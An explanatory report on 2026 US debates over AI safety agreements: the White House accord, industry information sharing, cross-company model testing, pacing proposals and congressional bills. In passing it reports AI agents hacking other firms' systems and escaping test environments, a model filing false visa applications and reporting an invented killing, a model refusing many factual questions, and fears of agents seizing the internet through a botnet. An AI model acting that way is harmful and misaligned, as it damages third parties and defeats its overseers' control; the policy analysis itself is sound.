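# Binding sector-wide commitments or shared safety technology in agreements among AI developers

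## The two kinds of agreement and where AI stands

In agreements among AI developers, companies that compete to build the most capable AI systems cooperate on making those systems safe. These agreements come in two broad kinds. In the first, companies share safety methods, tools and test results, but each firm decides how fast and how carefully to build. In the second, they accept obligations that cover the whole industry, written by a legislature or an industry-run body. The choice between them became a pressing political question in the United States during 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) from several companies broke into other firms' systems. On 29 September 2026, leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page safety accord with President Donald Trump at the White House. The accord has elements of both kinds and sets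 no penalty for ignoring them.

### Why developers race

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

These companies sell similar products to many of the same customers, who can switch to a better model fairly easily, so a few months' delay is expensive. Leading technology firms are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other AI infrastructure, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Governments add to the pressure. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that on the day of the signing Trump described AI as a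 contest between the United States and China with no second place. Haste can also affect safety work. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-source models. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing.

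A company that slows down on its own bears the whole cost and gets a small part of the benefit. Suppose each of five developers has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a disaster. If one stops work altogether, it loses its business, and the chance of a disaster from any of the five falls from about 4.9 percent to about 3.9 percent. If all five halve their own risk, the chance falls to about 2.5 percent and no company loses ground to a rival. Even then, each company would do best commercially by carrying on as before while the other four took care, which economists call free-riding.

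In September 2026, the day before the White House meeting, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "pacing our progress". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, has distanced Meta from calls for a slowdown. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, said in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that if the United States slowed down, its adversaries would carry on.

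The argument is weaker for accidents that one company can prevent by itself. For example, OpenAI can keep its own agents from breaking into other people's servers, and it faces a lawsuit when it fails, as it now does over Hugging Face.

### Content and legal force

Technology sharing means giving rivals safety methods, tools, test results or incident reports without requiring them to use what they receive. A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. A binding commitment is a promise or rule that carries legal or contractual consequences if broken.

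What an agreement contains and what legal force it has are separate questions, though people often merge them into a single choice between "sharing" and "binding". Two companies could sign a contract that obliges each to give the other its test results, which would be technology sharing with legal force. A company could also publicly promise to submit every model to an outside inspector, which is a demanding commitment, but one it could drop the next day without legal penalty.

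An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 falls into the same gap. It invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, so that officials can look for cybersecurity threats. One would expect a licensing law to include early government inspection, but the order bars the government from making any of it mandatory, according to Straight Arrow News' *New executive order asks AI companies to share models*.

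### Meckling and Chung's three types

There was similar confusion among climate negotiators in the late 2000s, when they argued over sectoral agreements, which cover one industry across companies or countries instead of a whole economy. Jonas Meckling and Gu Yoon Chung's *Sectoral Approaches to International Climate Policy* (2009) sorted the proposals by actor (governments or companies) and content (targets or technology cooperation). It treats technology cooperation as one type, whoever takes part, so there are three types instead of four. The climate examples below come from their seminar slides, *International Climate Policy for a Post-Kyoto World* (2009).

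- **Government targets and timetables.** Japan proposed in 2008 that rich countries take economy-wide emission targets while developing countries took mainly sector-by-sector ones. The June order, with its 30-day window before release, is a weak AI example. A statute would be a full one.
- **Industry targets and timetables.** Companies regulate themselves across an industry, as aluminium producers did when they set out to cut their emissions of perfluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The White House accord belongs here, because its main clauses describe what companies should do.
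- **Transnational technology cooperation.** The Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate brought seven countries together in eight task forces of officials and industry representatives. An AI counterpart is the channel for handling AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026.

The fit is imperfect. The accord covers only American companies, and it sets procedures, whereas the aluminium industry had a quantity to reduce. The two criteria also leave out legal force, since a target of either kind can be binding or non-binding. The slides describe "no-lose" targets, for example, under which developing countries would earn carbon credits for beating a target and face no penalty for missing it.

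Meckling and Chung listed four conditions that favour industry self-regulation: similar products, few producers, exposure to trade, and data for monitoring and verifying what each producer does. AI meets the first three fairly well but does badly on the fourth, because developers have no agreed measure of how safe a model is, whereas a smelter can measure the gas it emits.

Their account of the politics also applies to AI. Japan and energy-intensive manufacturers wanted sector targets, partly because they feared leakage, the shift of a restricted activity to companies or countries outside an agreement. Developing countries, especially China and India, suspected protectionism and insisted that "sectoral approach" should mean technology transfer. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection and competition agency), has voiced a similar suspicion about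 AI, warning that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that serve as an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord's subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its title uses "super intelligence", the term Trump ordered federal agencies that same day to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Besides Trump, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose main business is the chips the others use to train their models. Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and two executives of the software company Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to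 Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

Most of the accord's text describes four "layers of controls and audits" inside each company. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the text clause by clause. On 3 December, officials and the signatories set dates for all four layers, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

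| Clause | What kind of clause it is | Date set on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking | Duty | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls and sees that problems get fixed | Duty | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
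| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Duty | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs | Duty | "Aim" to hold a review meeting by 31 January 2027 |
| Regular meetings among the companies on safety standards and best practices | Knowledge sharing | None |

All four duties concern how a company checks itself. None of them limits how capable a model may be, how fast a company may train the next one, or what test result should stop a release, so the accord does not pace development. The audits also do little to share knowledge, because auditors report to the company's own board committee and the accord has no provision for passing their findings to rivals or the government. No clause lets one signatory inspect another, although Trump told reporters that the companies were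 "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Companies would share knowledge only at the regular meetings.

A former official of CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, criticizes the accord's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers, and a government lawyer would strike both words because nobody can show that a company has broken them. The wording is firmest in the promise to meet regularly on standards, the only place where "will" appears. The criticism goes slightly too far, since the accord ends with the companies calling themselves "committed" to the controls and audits. But even with firmer wording,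 the accord would leave it to others to make it effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, as the law requires of a CFIUS agreement with a company.

Lawyers and reporters agree that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no federal requirement, imposes no penalty and puts no agency in charge of compliance (National Law Review, *Trump's AI Accord*). The signatories also did not settle who chooses the external auditors or what standards those auditors apply, as NDTV Profit (2026) noted the day after the signing. A company that picks its own auditor, with no common standard, has a reason to pick a lenient and cheap one. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by a technology auditor, argues for rules on auditors partly because careless auditors otherwise undercut those who do the work properly. OpenAI and Anthropic had already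 committed to independent evaluators before the meeting, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, so the third layer adds little for them beyond a date.

The dates came from the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, an interagency task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the task force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which means around the start of February 2027. The year-end deadline for hiring external auditors does not change the accord's legal force. A company with no auditor on 1 January will have broken no law and will have no liability to anyone. The deadline does make failure easier to see, because a journalist can ask whether a company has hired an auditor, whereas nobody could prove that it had stopped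 believing it should have one. The phrase "minimum internal standards" is less useful, because it could mean one minimum for all six companies or a different one for each.

Existing law may supply some of the force that the accord lacks. Kupor has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance and pursue enforcement, citing product liability law as one basis. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and it might have a case against a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor. The government had these powers before 29 September. Officials have also described duties without specifying penalties. After Anthropic disclosed that Claude had filed false visa applications and reported an invented killing to the Philadelphia police, the SI Force declared that notifying the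 authorities of such incidents and repairing the damage was not optional. It did not specify any punishment for late reports, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

### Three positions

Opinion on what should follow the accord divides roughly three ways. Some want companies to share only safety technology, with each developer controlling its own pace. Huang expressed an optimistic version of this view at the White House, saying there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety".

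Others want obligations set by law. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the risks. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. Some developers have also asked for legislation. OpenAI published a proposal for federal rules in June 2026, in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill in the House (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

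A third group wants the industry to write and enforce its own rules through a standards body of the kind developers are now planning. The accord's meetings on standards could grow into something like this. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path toward self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions open.

Much of the disagreement is about what companies do with better safety tools. If developers that can catch more faults respond by releasing models sooner, which is called risk compensation, sharing those tools may leave total risk unchanged. The two sides also disagree about whether companies keep unenforced promises, and the voluntary pledges of 2023 and 2024 offer some evidence on this.

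Another question is who knows enough to write the rules. According to a National Law Review analysis, a law prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that technological advances overtook the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. But OpenAI argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no private company can replicate.

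People also disagree about leakage, since a rule for six American companies does not bind the firms that declined to sign or any developer in China. They disagree about competition law too, because a joint promise by rivals to slow down could look like a cartel.

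## The case for sharing safety technology only

Developers can share safety methods without first agreeing on how fast AI should advance or who would punish violators, which supporters of sharing only technology see as the approach's main advantage. A developer that shares a method for detecting hackers can also keep using it, which would not be true if it gave away a chip. If one developer spends $10 million on such a method and gives it to four rivals, all five companies are better defended for the cost of developing it once.

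In the earlier example, five developers each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing a disaster. A shared method that cut every company's risk by a fifth would reduce the total risk about as much as one of the five closing down. This assumes that all five use the method and that none responds by releasing models sooner, a problem known as risk compensation.

Sharing also needs little enforcement. A company that receives a list of tricks for getting past a chatbot's safeguards gains by using it, because many of the same tricks will work on its own chatbot. If a company has instead promised to slow down, its rivals need some way to inspect it, because it gains by cheating.

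An agreement to share only safety technology can include firms that refuse limits, much as the Asia-Pacific Partnership included the United States and Australia while both stood outside the Kyoto Protocol's binding targets. Meta opposes a coordinated slowdown, yet it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit that works on AI safety and security. The other members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and the Chinese developers do not belong, so the Forum does not yet include as many developers as an agreement of this kind might.

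Rules can also go out of date faster than legislators can amend them. In June 2026, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee in testimony titled *The AI Security Landscape* that Anthropic's Mythos model had become the first to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of hacking skill. A legal threshold based on CyBench scores would no longer separate one strong model from another. Companies that only share tests can switch to a harder one as soon as one is available.

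### Zuckerberg's position

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis quickly backed him. Mark Zuckerberg replied on X three days later that each developer has "the responsibility and incentive to move at the pace required" for safe training (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He said that developers already face "significant liability" for harm. He also expected customers to reject bad products: "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026).

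Zuckerberg's main example was Muse, Meta's AI agent, which the company held back for several months over safety and security concerns. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote. Later that month he said in an NBC interview, "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination" (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia similarly thinks companies should pause when they find that a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

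Zuckerberg accepts shared information and internal oversight but rejects a common limit on speed. Some press accounts make him sound more absolute. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) described Meta as arguing that no public or private entity should govern AI. But in an August essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg said Meta was giving its independent directors the power to approve safety criteria and check each release against them, and he thought an industry-wide version would help. He proposed that developers give the government copies of new models partway through training, so that officials could start repairing critical systems early. He also wrote that companies should "coordinate and adjust" if a self-improving AI showed signs of harmful behaviour. Three days after the NBC remarks appeared, he signed the White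 House accord.

Zuckerberg also argues for spreading AI widely. If one person had a superhuman hacker, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would find and repair the flaws first. This is plausible for software, which its owners can patch. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because a population can't be protected as quickly as software can be patched. Zuckerberg grants that there is little precedent for that case, and he would put controls on the production and distribution of harmful materials.

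The argument from customers works best for faults that customers notice. Someone whose agent books the wrong flight will complain or switch to another product, but may never learn that the agent broke into a stranger's server while booking it. Liability helps with such hidden faults only if the victim can trace the damage and the company can pay for it, and no company could pay for the worst disasters that researchers worry about. The Muse delay is evidence that a company will sometimes wait. But the August essay calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", which suggests how much a company loses by waiting when its rivals do not.

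### What companies share, and how

The simplest way to share a method is to publish it. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model holds long test conversations with another, and a third scores the results for bad behaviour. Anyone can run it, including a Chinese developer or a university.

Companies also publish accounts of their own failures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents too. A rival that reads such a disclosure can look for the same weakness in its own test environment. Amodei has urged companies to do this instead of attacking the competitor involved.

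Some information is too sensitive to publish, because it would help attackers as much as defenders. In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden White House that they would share safety practices with one another, along with what they learned about how users get around safeguards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum five days later, at first without Meta or Amazon, as Ee and O'Brien recount in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. It took until March 2025 for all the members to sign an agreement on what they could exchange. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

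- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and information about who is behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as skill at hacking, at helping to make chemical or biological weapons, or at acting without human direction.

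The agreement is voluntary, but recipients may use the material only for safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards or preparing for incidents. By February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance on prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses, and it planned to try sharing with developers outside its membership. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it is judging its own work and has not named any of the improvements in its public updates.

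The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates voluntary information sharing among developers from incident reporting, where a developer notifies an authority after a defined event. It warns that badly drawn reporting duties can damage voluntary sharing. If a company that tells a rival about a near miss must then report it to a regulator, its lawyers will advise it to say less. This is one of the better arguments against adding legal duties to the present arrangement, although a legislature could avoid most of the problem by exempting what companies tell one another from the reporting rules.

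#### Testing one another's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, behaved at least as well as Claude in simulated situations, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

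Neither company had to share its model's weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) or explain how it trained them. Each learned something its own tests were unlikely to reveal, because the two companies had struck different balances between letting a model guess and having it refuse to answer. But the models were already on sale, so the findings could not delay a release, and neither company was obliged to fix the problems the other found.

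Cooperation has since widened. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in September 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). He compared this cooperation with aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades.

#### Project Glasswing

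Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos, a model it had not released to the public, so that they can find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. A rival that joined either programme could find flaws in its own software without being told how the model was built.

Giving defenders access to Mythos gives them a head start without asking any developer to slow down. However, Anthropic decides who gets access, and the organisations most in need may be the hardest to reach. Meserole named small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government as especially exposed, because automation makes it worthwhile to attack targets that skilled hackers used to ignore. A small water utility may have no staff who could act on what Mythos finds, so it would benefit mostly from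 repairs to the software it buys.

### Which safety knowledge rivals can share

Some safety work also makes models more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers developed this method largely to make models do what people intend. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Sharing the method with a rival would therefore also have given it a much better product. Zuckerberg's argument about customers has the same implication. If people will pay for agents that do as they are told, the techniques for building them are commercial secrets.

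Some safety knowledge is itself dangerous. A good test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, for example, has to contain good questions about making pathogens. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes three levels of disclosure that Forum members have outlined for biological tests: some results go to the public, some only to trusted experts, and some stay inside the company.

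Sharing between the United States and China is harder still. Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judged research topics by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opening to do harm. They concluded that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. A verification mechanism might let an inspector confirm that a data centre is running the job its owner declared, without seeing the model. A protocol might describe how to cut a model off from the internet before testing it. Neither would make anyone's model much more powerful. The Forum's existing channel would be a poor place for this work, because some of its members use it to defend themselves against Chinese developers.

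### Secrets

A serious objection to relying on sharing is that companies share their most valuable secrets least. The Forum partly accepts this, warning in its 2026 brief that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear competitive disadvantage. The Forum's three categories mostly concern what attackers do and what a model could do in the wrong hands. They include little about how each company trains its models to behave, the knowledge that matters most if the danger is a model pursuing its own aims.

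That knowledge is becoming more valuable as AI takes over more of the research. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable with safeguards that stop outsiders from using it to develop frontier AI, while its own researchers were using Fable and Mythos to automate much of that work, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. Anthropic cited national security, but the policy also keeps a powerful research tool from its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which motive counted for more.

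Timing is also a weakness. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, reviewed the voluntary frameworks of the time and found that none required developers to disclose dangerous capabilities before releasing a model. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its safety report twelve weeks later. Pistillo and Stix recommended that developers send early warnings to government AI safety institutes, which do not compete with them. This and Zuckerberg's proposal to give officials unfinished models would both ease the fear of helping a rival, but without a duty to disclose, companies would still choose what to hand over and when.

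### Distillation and revenue

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. They call it adversarial when an outsider does it against their terms of service. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to exchange information about such attempts, particularly by Chinese companies, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

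Meserole told Congress that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards. If whoever made the copy releases it openly, anyone can use those capabilities for an attack, with no safeguards to stop them.

The exchange also protects revenue. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, and OpenAI complained to Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its work. Two senior Trump officials have called the practice "stealing", and Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* noted that they seemed to care mainly about unfair competition. The American developers have not shown how much of China's progress depends on distillation, and the Forum's members disagree about whether it is wrong. Zuckerberg defends "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe",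 which would help Meta catch up.

The exchange can still be useful when the motive is mixed, and companies will probably keep cooperating where it is profitable. Even then, they limit what they share because they are unsure what antitrust law allows. The worry has some basis, since the US government sued carmakers in 1969 over an agreement on pollution-control technology. But the companies' cooperation against DeepSeek is weak evidence that they would share what they knew about a flaw in the way all of them train their models. The distillation reports concern a common adversary that costs all three companies money, while fixing such a flaw would be expensive and bring in no revenue.

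## The case for obligations set by law

Supporters of binding law argue that competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, said in October 2026 that AI has "too much of a collective action problem" for companies to police themselves, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. On this view, restraint will last only if it covers every serious competitor, and a statute, unlike a promise or a contract, also covers companies that would never have volunteered.

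One company's refusal to take precautions can also raise the risk from the others. If four of the five developers in the earlier example halve their 1 percent risk and the fifth refuses, the yearly chance of a disaster is about 3 percent, not much worse than the 2.5 percent if all five took part. But the fifth company can now release models sooner and win customers from the other four, which gives them a reason to drop their precautions. The company that refuses may also be the least careful. If its own risk were 3 percent, it would account for more than half of the total risk after the others halved theirs.

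Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that legislation should require them everywhere. He compares AI with social media, where he thinks Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves. The case for law therefore depends on Congress writing a rule that works, and its critics focus on this point.

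### What people inside the companies have asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement. They warned that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might advance faster than people can understand or control them. They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,300 people had eventually signed, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, which was promoting a House bill written in response. The bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, to track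 how well AI systems can develop their own successors.

The employees asked for the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. Their statement is good evidence that people who know the work feel the competitive pressure, because many of them would lose money if their employers fell behind. It is weaker evidence of what the companies would accept. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, signed it two months before Mark Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination.

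Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed, and in September he set out a plan of his own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to contribute substantially to building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. An extra year or two of work on alignment, he thought, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

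1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this alone and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

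The second and third steps depend heavily on the first, because a limit on speed means little if nobody outside the company can see whether the company keeps to it. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank supervisor can draw on a regulator's powers, while an evaluator invited by a company has only the access the company grants.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the proposals, as described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), companies would assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally,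 and the government could block models it judged unsafe. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one, and would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing its models further.

Amodei wants these rules to supplement existing liability law, so that a company that complied with the statute could still be sued for negligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, agrees with him on that but doubts that the first principle would have much effect. He does not see how a law could define a risk report that an unwilling company, Anthropic included, would find hard to game. Government authority to block a model partly addresses this objection, because a misleading report would no longer be enough to secure a release. Officials would still need a way to detect that the report was misleading.

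The rules Anthropic lobbied for had looked weaker than those in the essay. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before the House, and thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the draft. A company's draft bill is usually better evidence of what it will accept than its chief executive's essay, and the revision will show how closely the bill matches the essay.

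OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint also relies on a federal check on frontier releases. CAISI would oversee the check, private assessors would evaluate the models, and developers would remain liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that the check would only be as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. It also questions the plan to build a new private assessment industry, because there are only about five frontier developers and the government might test their models faster and more independently. It considers liability the hardest part to settle because the blueprint states a principle but not a standard that a court could apply.

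Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas would go much further. In September they announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying "superintelligence", which WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) says they define partly as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. A ban is simpler than a speed limit once everyone agrees on what it covers, but agreement would be difficult here because a model can beat experts at mathematics and still fail at tasks that most people find easy. Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. A US statute could not stop those states, so a complete ban would also need binding international rules.

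### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in how much they leave to the companies.

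| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat); Jay Obernolte (Republican) co-led the July version | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for the biggest spenders | Frontier developers | Developers of advanced models |
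| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Meet safety standards set by the government | Obtain approval before release |
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verifiers |
| Power to block a model | Temporary emergency orders | Commerce Secretary can block a release | Government can refuse approval |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

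The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, explains the version introduced in July. Every developer above the computing threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must also undergo a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending must hire a licensed verifier, who can see unredacted records at any time. The verifier judges whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh what remains. This standard is loose enough that two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

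The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or to $1 billion in property damage. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage. OpenAI would probably have had to report it as a loss of control, but the Commerce Secretary could have halted the model only by finding that far greater harm was imminent. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it.

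Most breaches of the FRONTIER Act would cost up to $1 million per violation per day. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per day, or at most $900 million for one violation lasting the full 90 days. A company spending tens of billions of dollars a year might decide to pay, so the criminal penalties for wilful violations matter more for the largest companies. The July version makes emergency orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This gives companies certainty but rules out any other federal power that might have served the same purpose.

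The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses pacing. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as in effect allowing it to ban fully automated AI research. The bill makes developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it also includes civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models. Of the three, this bill comes closest to Amodei's five principles, and under it the government would pay the evaluators.

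Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, a description that implies developers already need approval before a release. The June executive order contains no such requirement. It keeps early government access voluntary and rules out using it as a basis for licensing, preclearance or permits, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported. Officials may well have more influence over release dates in practice, but a developer that did not wait for them would not violate the order.

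Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a separate bill in November that would make the reviews compulsory. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This would protect companies from endless delay, but developers could release models before an understaffed agency had finished reviewing them.

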